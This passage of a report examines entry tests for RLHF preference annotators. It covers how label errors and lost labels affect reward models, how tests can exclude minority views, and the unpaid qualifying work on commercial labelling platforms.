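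Their evidence has weaknesses too. It compares successive pilot rounds, so practice may have contributed to the increase in agreement. Higher agreement also doesn't necessarily mean better judgement. If annotators ignore a debatable fault because the instructions tell them to, they will agree more often, even if the fault would have mattered to someone using the response.

A project could separate the effect of the entry test from that of the new instructions by randomly assigning applicants to the old or new instructions and testing all of them. It would then let everyone work for a while, including those who failed, and compare the accuracy of those who passed and those who failed under each set of instructions. If the new instructions raised both groups' accuracy by the same amount and those who passed still did better, the project would know that each measure helped on its own.

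The OpenAI projects used several measures at once, so their results are evidence only about the combined effect. Annotators received instructions, examples, feedback and answers to their questions in a shared chat room, and had to pass a test. Combining these measures may be sensible, since a company needs good labels more than it needs to know which measure produced them.

### What laboratories still disclose

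These two OpenAI papers are unusually detailed. Chalkidis (2025, *Decoding Alignment*) searched public documents on six families of language models, dating from 2022 to the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, for information about how their developers collected preferences. The table shows what he found about how developers chose annotators.

| Model family | Early documents | Later documents |
|---|---|---|
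| OpenAI's GPT | The InstructGPT screening test (2022) | No further information |
| Anthropic's Claude | Mainly US annotators with Mechanical Turk's "master" qualification; no filter on agreement (2022) | Outside platforms recruit and manage the annotators (2024 and 2025) |
| Meta's Llama | A multi-step assessment (2023) | No further information |
| Google's Gemini | Attention to demographic diversity in some work; nothing specific about screening (2023) | No further information |
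| Google's Gemma | No information | No information |
| Alibaba's Qwen | No information | No information |

Anthropic's early work contrasts with OpenAI's. In 2022, Bai and colleagues kept the annotators who did the most work and stated that they didn't filter people by agreement or any other direct measure of label quality. They mostly let annotators decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, hoping to get more varied data. Requiring annotators to agree with the researchers before they could start would have fit poorly with that approach.

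One project asked annotators to record how strongly they preferred a response, then dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences. OpenAI's summarization team, however, had found that its low-confidence labels were worth keeping. The tasks and scales differed, so both teams may have been right about their own data.

Anthropic collected usable preference data without testing annotators on agreement. No tested group did the same work, so it is unknown whether testing would have improved the data.

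For Llama 2, Meta tested whether candidates understood the guidelines, shared its view of quality and sensitive topics, and could read and write well. Candidates also graded responses and wrote their own. Meta described these tests when discussing the people who wrote example responses, and Chalkidis says it is unclear whether the people who supplied the roughly 1.4 million preference comparisons also had to pass them.

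Labels from differently chosen annotators also ended up in the same reward models. Meta started with public datasets while it collected its own comparisons, and later trained on a mixture of both. The public data included Anthropic's comparisons, from people who had not been filtered by agreement, and OpenAI's summary comparisons, from people who had passed an agreement test. A developer with such a mixture could compare how useful each source was per label, but differences in the prompts would make it hard to attribute any difference in usefulness to the agreement test.

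Later reports focus on test results and new abilities. Chalkidis found that developers still fairly often describe the form of the labelling task, such as choosing between two responses or ranking several, but say little about how they select and train annotators. He worries that this omission hides the workers' part in building the models.

Developers may have several reasons for disclosing little about how they test annotators. They treat preference data as a commercial asset, and outside companies now handle some of the recruitment. Some developers also rely less on human labels than before. Meta's report on Llama 3, for example, states that most of its later training data came from models. Companies may still test annotators, but outsiders can't learn what pass marks they use, how many applicants fail or whether the tests improve the resulting models.

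Some smaller research projects, such as *RiskCueBench* and *LLMAdBench*, describe their tests, so other researchers can copy them. To measure a test's effect, researchers would also need labels from the people who failed it, but projects that reject applicants before they start labelling never collect those labels.

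## How label errors and lost labels affect the reward model

A gate makes the remaining labels more accurate but leaves fewer of them, unless the project pays other people to replace the missing ones. Whether the reward model improves depends on how much accuracy rises, how many labels are lost, and what kind of mistake the gate removes.

### Random errors flatten the scores

Suppose a share p of careful people prefer response A to response B, and annotators mark the wrong response at random a share e of the time. The share of recorded labels that favour A is then

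1/2 + (1 − 2e) × (p − 1/2)

Random errors move this share towards one half, but never past it if e is below 50%. The table shows the score gap that the Bradley-Terry formula gives for a clear pair and a close one.

| Random errors | Score gap if 90% prefer A | Score gap if 60% prefer A |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.20 | 0.41 |
| 10% | 1.52 | 0.32 |
| 20% | 1.05 | 0.24 |
| 30% | 0.66 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |

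A reward model trained on enough labels still ranks A above B when 30% of the labels are wrong. If there are few labels, chance can more easily reverse a small gap between A and B than a large one.

In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) swapped the preferred and rejected responses in randomly chosen pairs from four public datasets. With 30% of the labels swapped, their reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their original accuracy, and their predicted probabilities clustered around 0.5.

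Those percentages make the models look more robust than they are. If a model was right 70% of the time before the swaps, a coin toss, which is right 50% of the time, would match 71% of its original accuracy. A model that keeps 90% of its accuracy drops from 70% to 63%, losing about a third of its advantage over guessing.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, ran a similar experiment on HH-RLHF, the dataset of 160,800 training pairs that Anthropic released in 2022. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The average score gap between preferred and rejected responses shrank much faster, halving at about 16% swapped labels for a small model and 33% for a larger one.

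A smaller gap does no harm by itself, because halving every score leaves the ranking unchanged. More worryingly, with 30% of the labels swapped, the small model reversed the original model's ranking on about 20% of the test pairs, and the correlation between its scores and response length rose from 0.16 to 0.29.

Wu also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses to a prompt. A model trained with half the labels swapped picked no better than chance, when scored by the model trained on the original labels. Yet the scores it gave its own picks rose as it had more responses to choose from, so a developer who watched only those scores would have thought the selection was working.

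### Shared errors teach the wrong preference

Suppose some pairs contain a long response with a subtle error and a short, correct one, and 70% of annotators choose the long response. The reward model then learns a score gap of 0.85 in favour of the wrong response.

More labels make this worse, because the reward model learns the wrong preference more precisely. The recorded share for the long response on such pairs is 70%, with a standard error of 4.6 points at 100 labels and under half a point at 10,000. Majority voting doesn't help either, because the majority of three such annotators chooses the long response 78% of the time.

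Some shared errors do less damage than this. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) compares two kinds of noise in training a reward model on graded preferences. With no noise, the model's average accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench was 84.3%. It fell to 75.7% when half the labels were arbitrary, but stayed between 80.8% and 84.6% when the labels contained a systematic shift. A shared error does serious harm when it changes which response is ranked higher, but if everyone exaggerates how much better the preferred response is, for example, the order of the responses stays the same.

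A gate can reduce label errors that favour longer responses if it includes known-answer items in which the longer response is flawed, but it can add to those errors if its accepted answers favour length.

### What a label is worth

For random errors, a simple formula weighs accuracy against quantity. If a is the annotators' accuracy, the shrinking factor 1 − 2e in the earlier formula equals 2a − 1. A real difference in what people prefer therefore appears in the labels at 2a − 1 times its true size. The chance variation in an average of N labels shrinks with the square root of N. Dividing the visible difference by the chance variation and squaring the result gives a measure of information proportional to

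N × (2a − 1)²

If a perfectly accurate label carries one unit of information, a label with 70% accuracy carries 0.16 units and a label chosen by coin toss carries none.

The 7-out-of-10 entry test from the earlier example admits 63% of applicants and raises average accuracy from 70% to 73.9%. Suppose the full pool of applicants would supply 10,000 labels, with each applicant supplying the same number.

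| What the project does | Labels used for training | Accuracy | Units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps everyone's labels | 10,000 | 70% | 1,600 |
| Deletes the labels of people who failed | 6,307 | 73.9% | 1,446 |
| Replaces those labels with ones from people who passed | 10,000 | 73.9% | 2,292 |
| Collects three labels per pair from everyone and takes the majority | 3,333 majority choices | 78.4% | 1,075 |

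Deleting labels reduces the project's information by about 10%, while replacing them increases it by 43%. Without a gate, the project would need about 14,300 labels to get 2,292 units of information. The gate takes fewer answers to reach that amount, even counting ten test answers for every applicant, if each admitted annotator labels at least 37 pairs.

Deleting labels can still help if the test is accurate enough. A gate that keeps 63% of the labels has to raise their accuracy to just over 75% to match the result of keeping everyone. The 50-item test with a pass mark of 35 keeps 53% of the labels at 78% accuracy, which leaves about 1,690 units, slightly more than keeping everyone would.

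By the same formula, dropping one annotator from a large group without replacing her adds information only if her accuracy is less than halfway from 50% to the group's average. In a group that averages 70%, she would have to be below 60%. Few people who have passed a reasonable test will be that inaccurate, which may be why leaving out weaker annotators didn't help OpenAI's summary project.

Giving weak labels less weight is better than deleting them. If the project knew which applicants were 60% accurate and which were 80%, and weighted their labels accordingly, the 10,000 labels would be worth 2,000 units in total. Deleting the labels of applicants who failed the ten-item test would reduce this to about 1,660. Weighting helps less when the project has only a rough estimate of each person's accuracy.

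Collecting three labels per pair does worst in the table because recording only the majority choice loses whether the vote was three to none or two to one, and because the project covers only a third as many pairs. It makes more sense if new pairs are expensive to produce, or if the project also uses the repeated labels to find unreliable annotators.

Three labels are also far too few to measure how people divide on a pair. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, calculated that estimating a split between 30% and 70% to within 10 percentage points takes 28 to 97 labels, depending on the confidence required.

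The formula rests on several assumptions:

- Annotators make their errors at random and independently of one another.
- Each person is equally accurate on every pair.
- People divide fairly evenly on the pairs. (On very clear pairs, accurate labels are worth more than the formula suggests.)
- The pairs that the project loses are no more useful for training than those it keeps.
- The project is trying to learn the same preference that the accuracy figures refer to.

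The formula also gives 40% accuracy the same value as 60%, because squaring removes the minus sign. But labels that are usually wrong are informative only to someone who knows to reverse them.

### How much the reward model improves

A 43% gain in information may improve the reward model's accuracy only slightly. Published experiments give a rough idea of how much accuracy improves.

The effect of losing 37% of the labels depends on how much the reward model benefits from more data. According to Shen and colleagues, doubling the data in OpenAI's summary project raised accuracy by about 1.1%. In their own tests, doubling the PKU-SafeRLHF data raised accuracy by 2.4% to 4.7%. Losing 37% of the labels undoes two-thirds of a doubling, so it would lower accuracy by about 0.7 to 3 points.

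Wu's experiment allows an estimate of the gain from better labels. In the formula, a drop in accuracy from 73.9% to 70% is equivalent to swapping about 8% of the labels. Swapping 10% lowered Wu's model's score by 0.9 points, so the gate might add a little under one point.

On these figures, a gate that only deletes labels would do about as well as having no gate, or somewhat worse, which fits the formula. A gate that also replaces the deleted labels would add less than a point. The estimate mixes datasets of different sizes, and errors would probably do more harm in a project with far fewer labels than HH-RLHF.

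Errors in the test labels also make any improvement look smaller than it is. If the labels are right only 75% of the time, with random errors, a true gain of two points shows up as only one point.

More labels also bring diminishing returns once a developer starts using the reward model to improve a language model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, had a large reward model label up to 300,000 comparisons, trained smaller ones on those labels, and measured how much better the selected responses became. The improvement grew roughly with

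√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K limits how far the language model may move from its original behaviour.

The researchers compare the task to choosing the highest of many random draws from a bell curve. The highest of 100 draws is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and the highest of 10,000 is about 3.9 above. Taking a hundred times as many draws increases the distance above the average by only about half.

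By this law, going from 10,000 to 14,300 labels would improve the responses by only a few percent. The law also held with random noise in the labels, but the experiments used the large model's scores as the ground truth, so they don't show what happens when annotators make the same mistake.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, varied both the accuracy and the number of labels. Their simulated annotators also took their answers from an existing reward model, but erred more often when its two scores were close:

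P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × score gap))

An annotator with a higher β makes fewer errors. The researchers trained reward models on 40,000 labels at each of six values of β, which produced error rates from 5% to 38%. They then fixed β at 1 and trained on 5,000, 10,000, 20,000 or 40,000 labels. They judged each reward model by having it pick the best of 500 responses.

The change in accuracy has a larger effect than the change in the number of labels under the information formula. At a 5% error rate, 40,000 labels are worth 32,400 units, compared with about 2,300 at 38%, a fourteenfold difference. Going from 5,000 to 40,000 labels increases the total only eightfold. The formula applies loosely here because these annotators were not equally accurate on every pair.

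Standard Bradley-Terry reward models got worse as the error rate rose. Classifiers trained to predict separately whether each response would win its comparison declined less, but the Bradley-Terry models did better than the classifiers when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. A developer can therefore get some protection against poor labels by changing the training method, without testing any annotators.

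### Removing pairs instead of people

Several research groups have tried to clean preference data by removing doubtful pairs, regardless of who labelled them. Lin and colleagues trained a reward model on HH-RLHF, used it to score both responses in every pair, and kept the pairs with the largest score gaps. They trained a second reward model on those pairs and used it to train a language model. GPT-4 then compared the language model's responses with the preferred responses in the dataset.

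| Language model | All pairs | Best random selection | Best selection by score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% |

GPT-4 preferred the trained model's response 5 to 11 percentage points more often when the model was trained on pairs selected by score gap than when it was trained on all the pairs, even though the selection discarded 40% to 60% of them.

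The table shows the best result from several selection sizes for both random selection and selection by score gap, but only a single result for all pairs, so the comparison favours selection. With Mistral, even deleting pairs at random seemed to help by 4.5 points, which suggests how much luck can contribute. Selection by score gap still beat the best random selection by 6 to 9 points, so luck probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

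Surprisingly, the second reward models were about as accurate on test pairs as the first. But their predictions were more confident, and the language models trained with them improved. A team that judged its gate only by the reward model's accuracy could miss a similar benefit.

These results don't show that testing annotators works. A gate removes the labels of anyone who fails the test, on clear and close pairs alike, whereas Lin and colleagues removed close pairs regardless of who had labelled them. Their method also keeps any mistakes that annotators share and the first reward model is confident about.

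Keeping only the clearest pairs can also make results worse. This happened to Lin and colleagues when they kept too few pairs, and they suspect that the reward model learned an oversimplified preference. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) describes the same problem, in which models trained only on the strongest preferences learn surface patterns.

Other researchers reversed doubtful labels instead of removing them. In *Secrets of RLHF*, the 20% of pairs with the weakest preferences made the reward model worse, and reversing their labels improved it. *RLTHF* (2025) reversed the labels that differed from a model's, which were 25% of HH-RLHF and 20% of OpenAI's summary comparisons. It then trained language models directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model, and reversing the labels improved results on both datasets.

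OpenAI had tested its annotators on agreement and Anthropic hadn't, but this may not explain OpenAI's lower figure of 20%. The two datasets contain different tasks, and a model's prediction can differ from a label because the model is wrong.

In Wu's results, by contrast, reversing the labels on the closest 30% of pairs nearly destroyed what the reward model had learned, while reversing the clearest 30% did much less damage. The small model changed its ranking on 40% of test pairs when the closest pairs were reversed and on 23% when the clearest were.

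The studies may disagree because they rank pairs differently. If the "weakest" pairs are those where a model scores the rejected response higher, many of their labels may be mistakes, and reversing them helps. If they are pairs where the two scores are almost equal, reversing all the labels makes many correct ones wrong. Before reversing labels, a project should have experts judge a sample.

### A small accurate dataset against a large one

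In *CHEEMS*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) trained one Chinese reward model on 37,618 comparisons labelled by people and another on 332,370 labelled by GPT-4o. They scored each model by averaging its accuracy and the share of prompts on which it ranked every pair correctly. The model trained on human labels scored 0.647, and the one trained on GPT-4o's labels scored 0.549, despite having almost nine times as much data.

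Random errors don't easily explain this result. When Wen and colleagues tested GPT-4o as a judge, it chose correctly on about 68% of comparisons. At that accuracy, its labels are worth roughly 44,800 units under the formula, while the human labels would be worth only 37,618 units even if all of them were correct.

GPT-4o probably kept making the same kinds of mistake, so training the reward model on more of its labels reinforced those mistakes. Some of them involved response length. When the researchers balanced the data so that the longer response won as often as the shorter one, the score rose to 0.571. Filtering GPT-4o's choices with a reward model trained on the human labels raised the score to 0.632.

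The comparison favours the human labels because people labelled the test data by the same procedure, so any bias they shared would count as correct. But the reward model trained on human labels also did better on RewardBench, an English benchmark from another team, with 89.7% accuracy against 82.2%. The two datasets contained different prompts, so label quality may not account for the whole difference.

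This is good evidence that a small dataset can beat a much larger one whose labels share a bias. It is weaker evidence about gates, because people and GPT-4o differ far more than annotators who score 60% and 80% on a test do.

### Why simulated errors are a poor substitute

Researchers like simulated errors because they can set the exact error rate and compare the result with clean labels, but real preference data usually already contains errors. If the original labels are 75% accurate and a researcher randomly swaps 30% of them, the accuracy falls to 60%. An experiment that reports 30% noise is then comparing data with 25% errors to data with 40% errors.

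Nobody knows the true error rate of most datasets. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, used software to flag doubtful labels in five public datasets. It flagged 1.4% of PKU-SafeRLHF, 39% of HH-RLHF and 48% of SHP, a dataset of preferences between human-written responses. If 48% of the labels in SHP were wrong, the dataset would be almost useless. The software more likely flagged many close calls and honest disagreements as errors.

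Real mistakes also depend on the pair. Lin and colleagues had GPT-4 judge 512 pairs from HH-RLHF twelve times each. It agreed with the recorded label 83% of the time on the 20% of pairs with the largest score gaps, but less than half the time on the 20% with the smallest. Swapping labels at random, by contrast, puts errors on clear and close pairs at the same rate.

*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that human labels contradicted the true reward 55% of the time in one robotics dataset and 60% in another. Randomly swapping fewer than half of the labels can't reproduce this, because it weakens the correct preference without reversing it. However, the "true" reward is a formula, and the annotators may have valued something it leaves out.

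More elaborate simulations include several faults at once. When comparing stretches of behaviour, the simulated annotators in *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) give some moments too much weight, choose partly at random, make occasional slips, skip pairs in which both options are poor and call close pairs equal. Such simulations are more realistic than swapping labels at random, but they cover only the faults the researchers thought of.

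Simulations also assume that each annotator has a definite answer, which an error then changes. Wu asked 50 people on Prolific to choose between responses and then explain their choices. In four of each person's 20 comparisons, the explanation page presented the rejected response as the chosen one. People reported the swap in only 9% of the 200 cases. Some may have noticed and said nothing, but the result suggests that many of the choices were not firmly held. It is also a reason to be careful about judging annotators by their explanations.

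Simulated errors therefore understate the harm from real errors if annotators share a mistake, and may overstate it if most real errors fall on pairs where the responses are about equally good.

### The missing experiment

The most direct test would be to train reward models on labels from tested and untested annotators who had judged the same pairs. A limited search found no such experiment, which is only weak evidence that nobody has run one. The Prolific study by Liu and colleagues came closest, but it did not include training a reward model.

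A project could settle the matter as follows:

1. Recruit a few hundred people, give all of them the entry test, and hire everyone whatever their score.
2. Assign the work at random so that each pair gets a label from at least one person who passed and one who failed.
3. Build an ungated dataset with one label per pair, drawing on the two groups in the proportions in which they applied.
4. Make a second dataset by deleting the labels of people who failed, and a third by deleting the same number at random.
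5. Make a fourth dataset that covers every pair with labels from people who passed.
6. Train several reward models on each dataset, using different random starting points and different selections of annotators.
7. Test the reward models on new pairs that experts have judged independently, and have other people compare the responses that each model selects.

Comparing the first and fourth datasets would show the benefit of better annotators, because the pairs and the number of labels are the same. Comparing the second with the third would show whether the gate removes worse labels than random removal does. Comparing the first with the second would show whether deleting labels helps overall.

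The pairs used to test the reward model should include both easy and hard ones. For pairs on which careful people disagree, the project should compare the model's predicted probability with the choices of a large panel that never took the entry test. Otherwise, an entry test that made the model more confident in the researchers' own taste could look like an improvement.

The experiment would have to be large. If two reward models rank 15% of the test pairs differently, detecting a one-point difference in accuracy with 80% probability takes about 12,000 test pairs, and detecting a three-point difference takes about 1,300. Expert judgements on 12,000 pairs would be expensive, which may be one reason nobody seems to have run the experiment.

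Projects that filter their data after collection already have the labels of people who failed, so they could compare the first three datasets without hiring more annotators. They would still need the expert judgements, and they would need enough overlapping labels to build the fourth dataset.

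## Who fails the tests: honest disagreement and the cost to workers

People who fail an entry test may be careless or unskilled, or they may disagree with whoever wrote the accepted answers. If a project rejects people for disagreeing, its reward model is trained without their preferences. Rejected workers also lose paid work, sometimes after hours of unpaid testing.

### One answer, three models

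Whether a dissenting answer is a mistake depends on why the project asked the question. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for an annotator. In the extension model, she stands in for the system's designers and tries to choose as they would. In the evidence model, she supplies information the designers lack, either about a fact or what a community thinks. In the authority model, she belongs to a representative group of people who have some right to decide how the system behaves.

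One of Coyne's contested questions is whether repeating the offensive words in popular songs is offensive. Suppose a user asks for a song lyric that contains a swear word. Response A quotes the lyric in full, and response B replaces the swear word with asterisks. The project's accepted answer is B, but an annotator marks A.

| The annotator's task | What her answer means |
|---|---|
| Choose as the designers would (extension) | She made an error if the designers want the word masked. |
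| Say which response quotes the line accurately (evidence about a fact) | She is right, and the accepted answer is wrong. |
| Predict what most people would prefer (evidence about a community) | She made an error if most people would choose B. |
| Give her own view as part of a representative sample (evidence about a community) | She made no error. Her answer helps to show how people divide. |
| Help decide how the system should behave (authority) | She cast a legitimate vote, though others may outvote her. |

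A project can fairly use this pair as a known-answer item if it wants annotators to imitate the designers. It can also use the pair to test how well annotators predict public opinion, but then the accepted answer should come from a survey of the public. In the last two rows, failing the annotator would mean rejecting a valid answer because of the preference it expresses.

Coyne advises against judging annotators by the designers' reference answers or by agreement rates when the annotators represent a population. This is sensible for contested pairs but goes too far if it rules out every hidden check. An annotator who hasn't read the responses hasn't expressed a preference between them, so a project can still check whether annotators read them.

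The extension model is acceptable in itself. Coyne argues that a company has a legitimate interest in how its product responds to users, and that the company remains clearly responsible for harm if annotators only extend its judgement. He puts InstructGPT in this category, because OpenAI selected annotators partly by their agreement with its researchers and said openly that it was aligning the model to the researchers' preferences. He objects when a company filters annotators this way and then presents the result as the judgement of independent people, because responsibility then appears to move to the annotators while the company keeps control.

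Outsiders often can't tell which role a company has in mind. Chalkidis found that developers all aim for helpful, harmless and truthful models, but often leave unclear who chose these objectives and rarely explain which comes first when they conflict. Annotators may not know either. Coyne points out that when they are instructed to check that responses are helpful, truthful and harmless, they aren't told whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own judgement. He suggests this may partly explain why annotators agree so little. If so, some of those who fail a test have only misjudged what they were meant to do.

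### How a gate removes a minority view

A few contested items can be enough for a test to shut out people with a minority taste. Suppose 70% of applicants prefer masked swear words and 30% prefer exact quotation. Everyone gives the accepted answer to clear items 95% of the time. On contested items, the accepted answer is the masked version, which those who prefer it choose 95% of the time and the others 5%. The test has ten items and a pass mark of eight.

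| Contested items in the test | Minority applicants who pass | Their share of everyone admitted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 30% |
| 1 | 93% | 29% |
| 2 | 69% | 23% |
| 3 | 10% | 4% |

About 99% of the majority pass in every case. One contested item excludes few dissenters, because the pass mark allows two mistakes, but three exclude nearly all of them.

With three contested items, the gate raises the share of labels for the masked response on pairs like this one from 68% to 91%. The Bradley-Terry score gap rises from 0.75 to 2.34, so the reward model's scores imply that a disputed question is almost settled. Two randomly chosen annotators agree on such pairs 84% of the time, up from 56%. Anyone who judged the labels by agreement would think the gate had worked very well, although no annotator has become more accurate.

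Filtering annotators after the labels are collected can have the same effect. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) tested three methods of finding annotators who gave unusual labels on fairly subjective tasks. Most spammers' labels looked much like those of good annotators. The few spammers the methods could reliably identify tended to follow a fixed pattern, and spammers' labels were often less random than those of honest annotators. The methods therefore risked removing people with minority opinions instead of spammers. They worked best when they removed only a small percentage of annotators.

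If half the pairs in a set depend on taste, a careful annotator whose taste differs from the majority's matches the majority on about 95% of the clear pairs and 5% of the contested ones. That is 50% overall, the same score as someone who tosses a coin. If the majority likes long responses, someone who always clicks on the longer one may score higher than both.

These results concern filters based on how people label, so they aren't evidence against a test made only of clear items. The study also used subjective tasks in general and didn't establish how large the effect is on preference pairs.

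### Disagreement between groups

Honest dissent is a bigger problem for a gate if it is concentrated in particular groups, because the gate may then exclude much of a group. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) compared how different people rated language-model responses:

- Men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did.
- Conservatives rated them 27.9% more sensitive than liberals did.
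- Black participants rated them 58% more sensitive and 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did.
- People aged 51 to 60 rated them 40.6% less helpful than younger participants did.

The percentages come from a type of regression that normally measures changes in the odds of a higher rating. If that is what they measure here, then when half of White participants gave a response a certain sensitivity score or higher, about 61% of Black participants would do so. That difference is real, but smaller than "58% more sensitive" suggests.

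Groups that rate responses differently may also still make the same choices, since one group can give every response a higher score and prefer the same response in each pair. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) is more relevant because it studied preferences between responses. In all five countries it covered, participants' preferences varied significantly along two dimensions that researchers use to compare cultures, traditional versus secular values and survival versus self-expression. The paper also criticises most earlier work for inferring such preferences from general social surveys, which don't include questions about language models.

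Data from representative groups are still scarce. Coyne blames the high cost of annotation and the heavy reliance on crowd workers, and cites the PRISM dataset (Kirk and colleagues, 2024) as one of the notable attempts to collect such data.

However, a popular answer can be wrong. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that average scores can hide important disagreements between groups, but also that people's feedback under-reports factual errors and favours assertive responses. If most annotators choose a confident response that contains a false claim, the project should keep the few who reject it.

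All this makes it plausible that agreement tests exclude some groups more than others. To find out, companies would have to compare pass rates by group.

### Ways to keep honest dissenters

The simplest remedy is to test only whether annotators understand the instructions and notice checkable errors, but a checkable fact doesn't always settle which response is better. Coyne's example is whether a model should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer. Although the result is a fact, the decision to refuse is political, and he thinks the public should have a say in it. A test item that pairs the correct name with a refusal therefore measures annotators' political opinions, even though it looks factual.

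Self-consistency checks don't penalise unusual tastes, but they could pass spammers who answer in fixed patterns, a type that *Balancing Quality and Variation* describes. If members of one group found a topic harder to decide, the checks would also remove more people from that group than from others.

A project could instead recruit by quota after the gate to give each group the right number of places. This restores each group's numbers but not necessarily its mix of opinions. If 60% of a group prefers exact quotation, only 13% of its applicants who pass the test with three contested items do. The pool would then look representative but exclude most applicants with the view that made the group different. The project should remove the contested items before it sets quotas. It may also face legal limits, as OpenAI did when it couldn't hire InstructGPT's annotators by demographic group.

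Quotas don't give annotators the authority that Coyne describes either. That authority depends on random or representative selection, and people who sign up for online labelling work are volunteers. A project therefore can't claim that its annotators speak for the public just because it accepts everyone who applies.

Another approach is to model annotators separately, so that disagreement between groups doesn't count as error. *NUTMEG* (2025) describes a method that uses annotators' subgroups to separate dissent from spam. In simulations, it found the right label for both a majority and a minority, though the minority had only a quarter as much data. According to the paper, ordinary item response models can make good annotators look poor when groups disagree systematically.

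*NUTMEG* needs enough people from each group to label the same items. If a minority makes up 20% of annotators and each pair gets three labels, 51% of pairs will have no minority label. Getting at least three minority labels on a pair with 95% probability takes about 30 labels, and many preference projects collect only one. The method also tends to overestimate disagreement when it is very rare and underestimate it when it is very common.

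Even with plenty of labels, somebody has to decide how much each group counts. Coyne describes jury learning, a method in which Gordon and colleagues (2022) modelled every annotator in a dataset and let the developer choose which people or groups determine the result, and in what proportions. This makes the choice visible but leaves it with the developer. No model can recover the preferences of people who never labelled anything because they failed the entry test.

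Coyne recommends separating the questions that a single preference label mixes together and collecting answers to each in the way that suits it. The last column of the table applies his distinctions to entry tests.

| Question | Annotator's role, according to Coyne | What an entry test can fairly measure |
|---|---|---|
| Should the tone be excited or neutral? | Extend the designers' judgement, perhaps adding evidence of what customers like | Agreement with the designers |
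| Is the stated dose of a medicine correct? | Supply evidence about a fact | Medical knowledge |
| Is it offensive to repeat a song's offensive words? | Supply evidence about community standards | Attention and comprehension |
| Should the model take a stance on who won the 2020 election? | Exercise authority | Attention and comprehension |

This would let a project be strict about medicine without also selecting annotators who share one view of swearing. But it would cost more, and the project would still have to decide what to do when the answers conflict, for example when the most accurate response is also the most offensive. Coyne accepts that his proposal doesn't settle this, but replies that any single reward model already contains an implicit weighting of such values.

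### Entry tests on commercial platforms

Companies such as Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI (through its platform Outlier) recruit many of the people who evaluate responses for AI developers. According to the Turkish news site Bianet, applicants start with a video interview conducted by an AI avatar. The software assesses the technical depth of their answers, how fast they talk and how often they say "um". It also uses their rhythm and pronunciation to assess how logical they sound. On Reddit, some applicants with doctorates complain that they can't see why they failed.

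Speaking fluently to a camera is a different skill from comparing two texts. Someone who stammers or is speaking a second language might do badly in the interview but label very well. Bianet's account includes no evidence that interview scores predict labelling accuracy.

Mercor claims to accept only 1% to 2% of applicants, but this rate doesn't show how well the company chooses them. If one applicant in ten could do the work well, a company that accepts 2% would reject at least 80% of the suitable people, even if everyone it accepted was suitable.

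The fullest account of conditions once workers are admitted is *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the advocacy group TechEquity and AWU-CWA, a union within the Communications Workers of America. They surveyed 160 US data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. Some respondents evaluated language models, while others rated search results or moderated content.

| Finding | Share of respondents |
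|---|---|
| Received no pay for qualifying tests | 53% |
| Received no pay for training | 26% |
| Received no pay for training (independent contractors only) | 56% |
| Found the metrics for staying in good standing somewhat unclear | 50% |
| Found those metrics very unclear | 36% |
| Had experienced a suspension | 31% |

Of those who had been suspended, 88% were not paid during the suspension. Vendors often use automated systems to flag people who miss a target, and may suspend them until they take another test. One former Outlier worker waited three months before a manager intervened. Another person pointed out that applicants can spend unpaid time on a test, pass it and still get no work.

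Some complaints are about the accepted answers themselves. A former Outlier worker with expertise in business said that a reviewer without that expertise had marked down the worker's response. The same worker said the projects "were subjective but they like to say it is objective". A worker in Texas had to reach 97% accuracy using guidelines that didn't cover many of the responses. These are single accounts, but they describe the problem one would expect when a company scores matters of judgement against a fixed answer.

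The survey can't show how common any of this is. The organisers recruited people through social media and worker networks, and those with grievances were probably more likely to respond, but the survey probably missed most people who failed an entry test and never got work. The survey has some independent support. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, which draws on more than 50 interviews, also describes training hours and meetings at Outlier as mostly unpaid.

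Krista Pawloski, who works on Mechanical Turk, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that platforms say they reveal little about suspensions in order to stop scammers. The concern is reasonable, since details of a failed check could help others cheat, but a platform can publish its pass mark and name the type of mistake without disclosing the test item.

Scale AI has defended its monitoring on similar grounds. In an October 2026 Straits Times article, *Scale AI rejects claims it illegally surveils AI-training workers*, the company says it uses standard tools to verify identities, prevent fraud, protect confidential information and pay people accurately. It adds that people know their pay rates before they accept a task. Neither point explains why someone should take a qualifying test for free.

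The company was responding to complaints that the privacy group noyb had filed in four European countries the day before. noyb also asked regulators to examine how Outlier assigns tasks, according to The Straits Times' *Privacy group files complaints against Scale AI over alleged worker surveillance*. If regulators do, outsiders may learn more about the rules for who gets which work.

### Lawsuits over unpaid time

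In the United States, independent contractors have no general right to a minimum wage or overtime. Plaintiffs in several lawsuits therefore argue that annotators are really employees, which would strengthen their claims to pay for all the time they work.

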